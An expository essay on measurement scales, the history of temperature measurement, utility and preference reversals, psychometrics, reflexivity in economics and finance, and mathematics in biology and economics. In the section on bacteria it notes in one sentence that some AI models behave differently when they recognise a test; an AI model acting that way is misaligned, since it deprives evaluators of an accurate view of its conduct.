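The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced this classification in 1946, also described weaker scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale of hardness, for example, ranks minerals from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond by which scratches which. Averages on this scale are meaningless because we could change the numbers without contradicting any scratch test. Talc and diamond average 5.5, which is less than the average of 7 for two pieces of quartz. If we gave diamond the number 100 instead, talc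 and diamond would average 50.5, which is more than the quartz.

An interval scale also shows which differences are equal, but its zero is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60 degrees Celsius, which is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Ratios of differences are meaningful, however. The rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is one and a half times the rise from 10 to 30, and the same is true in Fahrenheit.

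A calculation is meaningful only if its result still holds under every change of numbers that the facts allow. This is a symmetry of labels, since switching from metres to feet changes the numbers but not the lengths. Better tests can also improve a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention that later tests, such as the Brinell and Vickers tests, put hardness on a ratio scale.

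### How temperature became measurable

Temperatures can't be laid end to end the way lengths can. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang traced how scientists learned to measure temperature anyway.

Scientists needed fixed points before they could measure temperature, and even the boiling point of water was unreliable. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts from Chang's book that the best thermometers of the 1770s gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc of Geneva spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be a steadier reference than the water.

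Measuring temperature between the fixed points posed a circular problem. A thermometer shows the volume of a liquid. To convert volume into temperature, we have to know how the liquid expands as it gets hotter, and to find that out we need a thermometer we already trust. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book of the same name, thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but disagree badly in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

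De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, which should give a temperature halfway between them. Mercury thermometers came closest to reading halfway. But the test works only if every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton objected that the mixtures proved little until someone had established this.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass read 354 and mercury in crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. The test needed no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a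 time. Passing the test did not prove that air expands evenly, and a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide drifted almost 3 degrees from the air thermometer.

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, objected that a temperature scale based on air was arbitrary because it depended on one substance. Sadi Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a unit of heat passing from a hot body to a cold one depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined his degrees so that a unit of heat descending by one degree always yields the same work. He made the new scale agree with the air thermometer at 0 and 100, but it gave about 180 where the air thermometer read 200.

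Carnot's theory was partly wrong. It assumed that an engine passes on all the heat it takes in, and in 1848 Thomson still thought that turning heat into work was "probably impossible". James Joule's experiments changed his mind, and in 1854 he replaced the definition with

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at the higher temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at the lower temperature T₂. An engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 1.366 units of heat for each unit it gives out. Boiling water is therefore 1.366 times as hot as melting ice. If we also want 100 degrees between them, the ice must be at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees. The zero is no longer a matter of choice, so temperature now has a ratio scale, and an object at 60°C is about 1.1 times as hot as one at 30°C.

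No one can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would not cool. They used the cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. According to the NYU slides, the difference was at most about 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100 degrees, and about 0.4 degrees at 300.

The calculation was circular too, because it relied on readings from the uncorrected air thermometer. But a circle like this does no harm if the error shrinks each time round. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the law for a real gas as

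pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant and φ a small correction that itself depends on T. One calculates φ from the uncorrected temperature, uses it to correct the thermometer, and then calculates φ again. At the melting point of ice φ is only about 0.0012. An error of a whole degree in T would change φ by about 1 per cent of that, and would shift the corrected temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree.

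Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to develop a theory, and then use the theory to correct the standard. Agreement among different kinds of thermometers provided further support. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and all of them put it near −40°C.

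### Reading utility from choices

Fisher and the other founders of neoclassical economics wrote equations for utility without an accepted way to measure it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s, using choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If L and N are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)N means playing L with probability p and N otherwise. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences obey four axioms:

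- Completeness: for any L and M, the person likes L at least as much as M, or M at least as much as L.
- Transitivity: if the person likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, they like L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: the person likes L at least as much as M exactly when they like pL + (1 − p)N at least as much as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero.

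All four hold if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ.

To find u for a particular person, we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of winning $1,000 at 1. We then ask the person what chance of $1,000 would be exactly as good as $400 for certain. If the answer is 0.6, then u($400) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If a 0.2 chance of $1,000 is as good as $100 for certain, then u($100) = 0.2. The theory now predicts a choice we have not asked about. A coin toss for $400 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so this person should prefer it to a certain $100.

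We could also have set the two starting values at 10 and 60. The same answers would then give utilities of 40 for $400 and 20 for $100, and the coin toss would still have the higher expected utility, 25 against 20. Each answer only places an outcome between two others whose utilities we chose, so any function au + b, with a positive, fits the choices equally well. The utility of $400 is three times that of $100 on the first scale but twice on the second, so this ratio means nothing. On both scales, however, the difference in utility between $100 and $400 is twice the difference between nothing and $100. Utility is therefore on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Since each person's scale has its own zero and unit, the theorem also gives no way to add or compare the utilities of different people.

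### When the answer depends on the question

If utility is a quantity, different ways of measuring it should at least rank the options in the same order. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average winnings are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. The experimenters asked 173 students which bet in each of six pairs they would rather play. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

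The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. No utility function can describe this pattern, because the preferences form a cycle. Suppose a student chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The student then prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer bet.

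Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and do not lower it enough to account for the low odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Reversals were less common, but still occurred, when students named the most they would pay for a bet.

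In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) report repeating the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and the players, some of them dealers themselves, bet their own money. Players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they priced the riskier bet higher. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 10 per cent of the time.

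The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake, and in 1979 they published experiments designed to rule out many possible explanations, such as weak incentives. When people chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent of the time with them. Incentives may not have made these reversals more common, but they clearly did not eliminate them.

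Practice sometimes makes the prices people put on bets more consistent with their choices between them. In experiments with repeated second-price auctions, people bid for the bets and saw the results immediately. In the first round, some people chose one bet but bid more for the other. After five rounds, the bids were mostly consistent with the choices.

### Does psychology have quantities?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects, more basically, that psychologists assume there are quantities to measure. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that scientists have to show that an attribute such as intelligence is quantitative, and then build a procedure to measure it. Psychologists skipped the first step, helped by Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things "according to rules", under which any consistent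 scoring system counts as measurement. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, points out that Stevens had a reason to want a broad definition, because a British committee had recently criticised his scale of loudness. Michell calls psychometrics pathological because its members accept a central hypothesis without testing it and hardly notice that they are doing so.

Researchers can test whether an attribute is quantitative even if it cannot be put end to end. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out what must be true if two quantities add to produce an effect that researchers can only rank. Suppose ability and hours of practice add in this way to produce performance on a task. Ben does at least as well after one hour as Ann does after two, and Cat does at least as well after two hours as Ben does after three. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling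 the terms common to both sides shows that Cat after one hour must do at least as well as Ann after three. If real rankings reliably broke this rule, ability and practice could not be quantities that simply add. Michell knew of no research programme devoted to testing whether psychological attributes are quantitative.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that the charge may apply to older test theory but is largely irrelevant to item response models. In the simplest of these, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

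P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is one half, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent. Researchers can check such a model against real answers, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that this tests all its assumptions together, since none can be tested in isolation. Michell, in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answers that the charge was against psychometricians and not their models. Michell also finds a good fit unpersuasive, because test designers usually throw out the questions that fit badly. That is a fair objection to many tests, though it would not apply to a model that fitted questions nobody had selected for the purpose. Uher (2021) still lists the untested assumption among psychology's problems with measurement.

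Another reply is that useful predictions often need much less than a ratio scale. Michell reports that Klaas Sijtsma and Ivo Molenaar think many uses of tests only require ranking people. For example, a university that wants to admit its hundred best applicants only has to rank them. The procedure that assigns students to schools in New York also needs only ranked lists. The Apgar score, which adds up five ratings of a newborn's condition, such as breathing and muscle tone, has no natural unit. Yet in a study by Brian Casey and colleagues of some 132,000 babies born at term, 244 in 1,000 with scores of 0 to 3 died within four weeks, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 with scores of 7 to 10.

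This reply works for prediction and some kinds of design, but not for finding a law like Newton's. Two scoring systems can rank people in the same order but give them different numbers, so a formula that multiplies or divides by intelligence would give different results depending on the system used.

### Is measurability a cause or a product of theory?

Some of the progress in measuring temperature came before a theory of heat, and some depended on one. Regnault compared thermometers without a theory of heat, and Thomson needed Regnault's steam data to calculate his 1848 temperature scale. But the ratio scale came from thermodynamics, so it would be unreasonable to demand a ratio scale from psychologists or economists before they have a good theory.

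A quantity can be real even when procedures for measuring it disagree. Water is densest at about 4°C, so a water thermometer falls as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees and ranks those temperatures in reverse order. Physicists were able to reject the water thermometer and keep the concept of temperature because other instruments agreed closely with each other, and thermodynamics later explained most of the remaining differences.

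Economists could likewise treat selling prices as a bad instrument whose error psychologists have begun to explain. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that such shortcuts can do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that there is one. Chang describes a similar assumption in physics, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. According to the NYU slides on the later chapters, the test of such an assumption is whether inquiry based on it leads to improvements. Corrections to temperature measurements became smaller and smaller. In measurements of utility, choices and prices agree after repeated auctions, but this could mean either that practice reveals what people wanted all along or that it teaches them what to want. This ambiguity hardly arises with temperature, because water does not learn from being measured, but researchers who measure the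 preferences of language models face it too.

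## What happens when the thing studied reacts to the theory?

When a central bank publishes an inflation forecast, firms and unions may use it to set prices and wages, which changes the inflation the bank was trying to predict. This is an example of reflexivity, the tendency of a system to change its behaviour in response to theories, measurements or policies aimed at it. A comet is not reflexive, because its course does not change when astronomers publish its orbit.

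Physical systems also respond to what people do to them. For example, a cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures. But the laws of heat cover that effect, and publishing those laws does not change it. In economics, the theory itself can affect what happens. This is a difference in kind that better instruments or faster computers would not remove.

### An inflation policy that works once

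In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained how such a relation can hold in all the past data and fail once a government relies on it.

In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product before they learn how prices in general have changed. Suppose a baker expects all prices to rise by 2 per cent, but the price of bread rises by 6 per cent. The extra 4 points may come from higher demand for bread, which is a reason to bake more, or from general inflation, which is not. If both kinds of surprise have varied equally in the past, the baker's best guess is that each accounts for half. Sellers therefore produce more whenever inflation is higher than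 they expected.

Lucas's equation is about output. A version for unemployment, with made-up numbers, is

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. If inflation has varied around 2 per cent for decades, people expect 2 per cent and the equation becomes u = 6 − 0.5π. The data then show 6 per cent unemployment in years without inflation, 5 per cent when inflation is 2, and 4 per cent when it is 4. An economist who leaves out expectations will find a stable relation, and more data of the same kind will only confirm it.

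Now suppose the government wants 3 per cent unemployment and raises inflation to 6 per cent. This works at first, but once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and inflation is still at 6. The government would then need 10 per cent inflation to get unemployment back down to 3 per cent. If it cut inflation to 2 per cent instead, unemployment would rise to 7 per cent until expectations fell.

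The slope of the relation can change too. In Lucas's model, sellers attribute a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of a surprising price rise to demand for their own product. Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If erratic policy raises σ² to three times τ², the baker attributes only a quarter of the extra 4 points to demand for bread, and surprise inflation has half its former effect.

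American unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969 while inflation rose from about 1 per cent to more than 5, much as the old relation between the two implied. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation was about 9. A steep rise in oil prices was partly responsible, so this is not a clean test of Lucas's argument. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Olivier Blanchard examined the period after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in October 1979. He found a clear direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little effect on the relation between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982. Lucas's argument gives economists a reason to expect such relations to shift when policy changes, but no reliable estimate of how fast.

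### When a measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. This is close to Lucas's point, but people now usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a measure used as a target stops tracking what it measured. The inflation example differs because the government's figures for inflation and unemployment stay accurate, and only the relation between them changes.

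In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford describe such a case from before the banking crisis of 2007–08. Investors relied on rating agencies to grade bundles of mortgages and other debts. Since riskier loans pay more interest, bankers had an incentive to fill each bundle with the riskiest loans that would still get a high grade. The agencies let them download the rating models as software, so the bankers could keep changing the loans and rerunning the model until they found such a bundle, and some automated the search.

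The mix of credit ratings stayed about the same while the loans got worse. Securities based on subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) eventually defaulted at around a hundred times the rates one rating agency's 2006 model had assumed. Falling house prices also contributed, so gaming explains only part of the error.

### A formula that became truer, then less true

In a passage that the philosopher Uskali Maki quotes, the sociologist Michel Callon rejects the idea that economists' formulas leave behaviour unchanged, "just as Newton's laws have not changed the behavior of falling apples". The best-studied example of a formula said to change behaviour is one for the price of options.

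A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula for its value in 1973, and Robert C. Merton refined the argument behind it. If we ignore interest and dividends, the formula is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂), with d₁ = ln(S/K)/(σ√T) + σ√T/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the option, S the price of the share, K the strike price and T the time left in years. The volatility σ measures how much the share price fluctuates in a year, and N(d) is the fraction of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below d. If S and K are both 100, T is one year and σ is 20 per cent, then d₁ is 0.1, d₂ is −0.1 and the option is worth about 8.

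Someone who sells this option can protect themselves by holding N(d₁), or about 0.54, of a share and adjusting the amount as the share price moves. In an ideal market the gains and losses cancel, so the position carries no risk and should earn the same as a safe loan. The formula gives the only option price for which this is true.

Traders can look up every input to the formula except the volatility, σ. They can solve for the volatility that an option's price implies. If the option above sells for 12 instead of 8, its implied volatility is about 30 per cent. According to the formula, all options on a share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

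Option prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula well at first. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie 2003) recounts that early tests in New York found only an approximate fit, and that the fit was initially even worse on the new Chicago Board Options Exchange. On the day the exchange opened in April 1973, call options cost 30 to 40 per cent more than the formula gave. MacKenzie and Bamford report that Mathew Gladstein, a trader using the formula, told Scholes, "Your model is a joke". Scholes persuaded him that the market was wrong, and Gladstein asked for more capital to sell the overpriced options.

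Black also sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. The traders used them to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one, which brought the prices closer together. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies were too small to matter economically. The formula's assumptions also became more realistic. The formula assumes that investors can borrow the full price of a share, which American rules did not allow in 1973. Regulators later let options dealers borrow that much if their holdings were close to the amounts the formula prescribed.

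Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured the formula's fit using pairs of options that differed only in their strike prices. For each pair, he calculated the smallest percentage error that the formula must make on at least one of the options, whatever the true volatility. For options on individual shares in 1976–78, this error was about 2 per cent. For options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, it was 0.7 per cent in 1986 and 1.6 per cent in 1987. It then rose to 7.0 per cent in 1988 and 15.3 per cent in 1992.

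When the stock market crashed on 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20 per cent and futures contracts on it fell by 29 per cent. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that, on the formula's assumptions, the probability of such a fall in the futures was 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The formula may also have made the crash worse. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a method based on the formula that required them to sell more as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which required more sales. MacKenzie and Bamford caution that it is hard to know how much this contributed to the crash.

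After the crash, traders charged more for protection against another one. In 1986, implied volatility ranged from about 18.5 per cent at low strike prices to 17 per cent at high ones. In 1992 it ranged from about 19 to 12.5 per cent, and this slope, known as the skew, has persisted. The same equation described prices poorly in 1973, well from about 1976 to 1986, and poorly again from 1988.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, gives the formula less credit. New York traders in the 1870s already charged more for options on more volatile shares, and their prices already had a skew. The biggest change since then was in the level of prices. For a share with a volatility of 30 per cent, Mixon estimates that implied volatility fell from 54 per cent in the 1870s to 36 per cent on a modern exchange. The gap between implied and actual volatility narrowed as soon as the Chicago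 exchange opened, which suggests the exchange did more to lower prices than the formula did.

This is a good explanation for the fall in prices, although the formula and the exchange arrived in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate. It is a weaker explanation for why implied volatilities became nearly equal across strike prices. If a skew was normal both in the 1870s and after 1987, something must have flattened it in between. Traders using the formula to look for differences in implied volatility are a plausible cause.

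### Bacteria that react without understanding

Organisms can also defeat attempts to control them. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948. As in Luria and Delbrück's cultures, mutations that confer resistance can arise before the bacteria are exposed to the threat. The drug then kills the sensitive bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

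Bacteria, however, react through selection, without understanding anything. A doctor can publish a treatment plan without affecting the infection, whereas people may react to a policy as soon as the government announces it, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Selection also has no foresight, so a drug that doctors introduce next year cannot cause a protective mutation to spread this year.

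Doctors can therefore plan for the reaction. Luria and Delbrück measured one mutation to virus resistance per 200 million bacteria. If resistance to a drug is equally rare, an infection with a billion bacteria probably includes some that resist it. But if resistance to a second drug requires a separate, equally rare mutation, only about one bacterium in 4 × 10¹⁶ will resist both, and a human body contains only about a thousandth of that number of bacteria. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

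### Putting the reaction into the theory

Economists can also plan for reactions, which is the best reply to the claim that reflexivity rules out mathematical laws. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can be correct even if voters react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 54 per cent of the vote without a forecast, but some supporters stay at home if victory looks certain. If a forecast of f per cent changes the result to 54 − 0.2(f − 50), a forecast of 54 would be wrong because the result would be 53.2. But the pollster can solve f = 54 − 0.2(f − 50) and publish 53.3, which will be right. A solution always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast, though finding it requires knowing how voters react.

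Economists did something similar with inflation. *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness* (Humphrey, 1986) traces how they added expectations to the Phillips curve and later assumed that those expectations were rational. In such models, each person "knows as much" as the economist (MacKenzie, 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). The equation for unemployment then predicts that any steady rate of inflation that people expect leaves unemployment at 5 per cent, and people cannot make this prediction false by learning it.

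Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make more detailed predictions. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Right-footed players find it easier to kick to the goalkeeper's right, and left-footed players to the goalkeeper's left. Kickers who chose their easier side scored 70 per cent of the time if the goalkeeper also went that way and 93 per cent if not. Kickers who chose their harder side scored 58 per cent of the time if the goalkeeper went the same way and 95 per cent if not.

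A kicker who always chose the easier side would be easy to stop. In equilibrium, each player chooses each side just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by favouring either. Let k be the share of kicks to the easier side. The goalkeeper is indifferent when 70k + 95(1 − k) = 93k + 58(1 − k), which gives k ≈ 0.62. Kickers chose that side 60 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives 58 per cent for goalkeepers, which is almost exactly how often they chose it. Footballers can read this theory without making it false, because it already allows for each player's best response.

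Lucas used the same approach to calculate how firms would react to a tax credit for new machines. Suppose a machine costs 100, the interest rate is 14 per cent and the machine loses 15 per cent of its value in a year. Buying it and selling it a year later costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent makes new machines cheaper next year too, so the resale price also falls by a tenth and the firm saves only 2.9. If everyone knows that the credit will end within the year, the resale price stays at 85 and the firm saves 11.4. Lucas also considered a credit that is typically available for one year and then absent for five. He estimated that each time it came into force, it could stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as a calculation that treats it as permanent would suggest.

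This works only if firms know the rule and economists know that they know it. Lucas thought it might be impossible to work out what firms had expected when the American government introduced a new tax credit in 1962. He saw no hope of accurately forecasting reactions to improvised policies. Auction designers avoid much of this problem because they write the rules themselves. However, *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) argues that the American spectrum auctions did not make auction theory true.

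Equilibrium models are also less reliable when the players can invent new options. In the 1976 European Championship final, Antonín Panenka chipped the decisive penalty softly into the middle of the goal while the goalkeeper dived to one side. A model with only left and right could not have predicted this. Bacteria can also do things a model leaves out, though they don't invent them. In the 1950s, researchers in Japan found dysentery bacteria that resisted four drugs at once, because genes for resistance to all four could pass together from one bacterium to another. Multiplying the probabilities of separate mutations underestimates the chance of such resistance. A theorist can add the new option and solve the model again, but only after someone has thought of it or seen it happen.

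## Were biology and economics given the wrong mathematics?

Some mathematicians and economists blame the weaker record of mathematics in biology and economics on the mathematical tools used rather than on the subjects. If they are right, biologists and economists may only need to wait for better mathematics, just as physicists without complex numbers would have had to wait to develop quantum mechanics.

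### Steps that are hard to reverse

Borovik thinks present mathematics is too weak for biology partly because molecular biologists study algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, which do not exist in physics. A cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, for example, and then reads the RNA three letters at a time to build a protein. Natural selection favoured cells that carried out such steps reliably, whether or not anyone could work out the steps from their results.

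Mathematicians call a step one-way if it is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. Borovik's example is multiplication. Anyone can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 on paper, but someone who sees only the answer, 2,021,027, has to try many possible factors. When the factors are primes of several hundred digits, ordinary computers have no practical way to find them, and much of the encryption in finance relies on this, although Borovik noted in 2021 that nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Mathematicians spend much of their time reversing operations, for instance when they solve equations, so they lose one of their main methods in a subject full of one-way steps.

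Evolution also searches blindly among an enormous number of possibilities. Borovik and Şükrü Yalçınkaya calculated in an algebraic structure with about 10⁹⁶⁰ elements, but they knew what they were looking for and could use the structure's symmetries. When Borovik evolved populations of algorithms on a computer, most runs got stuck at solutions that no small change could improve. He suspects that many solutions in living cells are also stuck in this way, and that some have no short description apart from their history.

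One-way steps cannot be the whole explanation, because physics has them too. In Simon's building with insulated rooms, a ten-degree difference between two cubicles shrinks to about 0.02 degrees in three hours. Calculating backwards turns an error of 0.01 degrees in the final difference into an error of about 4 degrees in the original one, yet the law is short and exact. Borovik himself discusses turbulence, which is irreversible and chaotic, and concludes that Kolmogorov could find a rule for it because large and small swirls break up in the same way. Molecules, cells and tissues do not resemble each other like this, because they became organised at different stages of evolution. So biology lacks a symmetry, and new mathematics would not supply one.

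A better argument for blaming the tools is that mathematics lacks some of the concepts biology needs. Gelfand used to say that the main problem in science is to find an "adequate language". Gromov (2025), in *Mathematics in Life, lecture 1*, lists biological information, function and purpose among the concepts that have no precise mathematical counterpart. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information depends only on how probable a message is, so two equally probable strings of DNA contain the same amount of information even if one encodes a working enzyme and the other encodes nothing.

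Borovik recommends using more probability, developing a new mathematics of arrangements in many dimensions, and rebuilding pure mathematics around computer-checked proofs and AI. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so the last of these is well under way. But a better way of proving theorems does not help biologists choose which quantities the theorems should be about.

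### Rashevsky's spherical cells

From the 1930s on, the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky tried to build a mathematical biophysics at the University of Chicago, starting with idealised cases as physicists do. In his theory of cell division, the cell is a sphere of radius R. If each unit of volume produces a substance at rate q, and the substance diffuses outwards with coefficient D, its concentration at the centre exceeds that at the surface by

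Δc = qR²/(6D)

Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the difference. Rashevsky argued that the diffusing molecules push on the cell's material, and that above a critical radius this push overcomes surface tension and splits the cell in two. He calculated a critical radius roughly the size of real cells.

When Rashevsky presented this work at a symposium in 1934, the biologist Charles Davenport objected that most cells are not spheres. Rashevsky replied that one has to study simple cases before complicated ones. Galileo had succeeded that way, but the air he ignored hardly affects a falling rock. Rashevsky left out the machinery that divides the cell. In animal cells, protein fibres pull the chromosomes apart, and a ring of other proteins then pinches the cell in two.

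Biologists mostly ignored Rashevsky's theories. His group rarely tested its models or proposed experiments that a biologist could carry out, and it published mainly in its own journal, which few biologists read. Hodgkin and Huxley also wrote equations for part of a cell, but they started from measurements and checked the impulses they calculated against recorded ones. Rashevsky's mathematics was at least as elegant as theirs, so biology did not lack elegant mathematics.

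One paper in Rashevsky's journal did become famous. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logical units. Their model was crude as biology, but it became an ancestor of today's neural networks.

### Prices that exist but may be impossible to find

Velupillai (2004), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in Economics*, argues that economists chose a kind of mathematics with no numerical content. He mainly criticizes general equilibrium theory. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, there are prices at which supply matches demand in every market at once. Such proofs rely on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer or on extensions of it.

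In its simplest form, Brouwer's theorem concerns a continuous function f that maps every number from 0 to 1 to a number in that range. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. At that point f(x) = x, which makes x a fixed point. Brouwer proved that the same is true for discs, balls and their counterparts in higher dimensions.

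To apply this to markets, let p be a list of prices, scaled so that they add up to 1, and let zᵢ be the demand for good i minus its supply. Now raise the price of every good that is in short supply, and rescale:

fᵢ(p) = (pᵢ + max(0, zᵢ)) / (1 + S)

where S is the sum of all the shortages max(0, zᵢ). If demand varies continuously with prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. For that list, pᵢS = max(0, zᵢ) for every good. Multiply both sides by zᵢ and add up the results. The left side is S·Σpᵢzᵢ, which is zero because people spend exactly what they earn. The right side is the sum of the squared shortages, so there are no shortages, and any good in surplus has a price of zero.

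The proof of Brouwer's theorem, however, doesn't show where the fixed point is. Suppose a continuous function moved every point of a disc. We could then draw a line from each point's new position through its old position to the edge. Sending every point to where its line meets the edge would push the whole disc onto its rim while leaving the rim in place, which is impossible without tearing the disc. So some point must stay where it is. Velupillai points out that Brouwer came to reject proofs that show something exists only by deriving a contradiction from its absence. Forty years after his original proof, Brouwer reworked the theorem without using such a contradiction.

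In the 1960s the economist Herbert Scarf developed a method for calculating prices that the rule above changes by as little as one likes. Economists use models based on this work to estimate the effects of taxes and tariffs. Velupillai objects that, again, there is no general procedure for getting from better and better approximations to an exact equilibrium. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have constructed an exact equilibrium, but it matters less in practice because nobody knows the demand for every good exactly. Still, prices that nearly balance the markets can be far from prices that balance them exactly.

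Velupillai would rather use equations in whole numbers, because people pay in whole cents. But in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Velupillai accepts this and suggests that economists collect and describe cases, as naturalists and accountants do. Under his reform, economists would therefore stop searching for compact laws.

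Computer scientists later found a more serious difficulty, which affects approximate equilibria too. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems called PPAD, which can be illustrated with a city of one-way streets. Every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. We start at a junction with only a street leading out, and have to find another junction with only one street. There must be one, because a driver who follows the streets can never return to an earlier junction and must eventually stop. But if each junction's label has 100 binary digits, the driver may have to pass through about 10³⁰ junctions to reach it.

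In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium in a game is as hard as any problem in this class, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to games with only two players. Chen and others then proved a similar result for markets whose consumers have fairly simple preferences. Most computer scientists think no fast method works for every problem in the class. If so, real markets cannot always reach their equilibria quickly, since a computer could imitate whatever the traders do.

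These results are about the hardest cases. If a rise in the price of any good increases demand for all the others, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly by raising the prices of scarce goods. But a different proof that equilibria exist won't make the hard cases easier. Better mathematics has revealed this limit of economic theory but hasn't provided a way around it.

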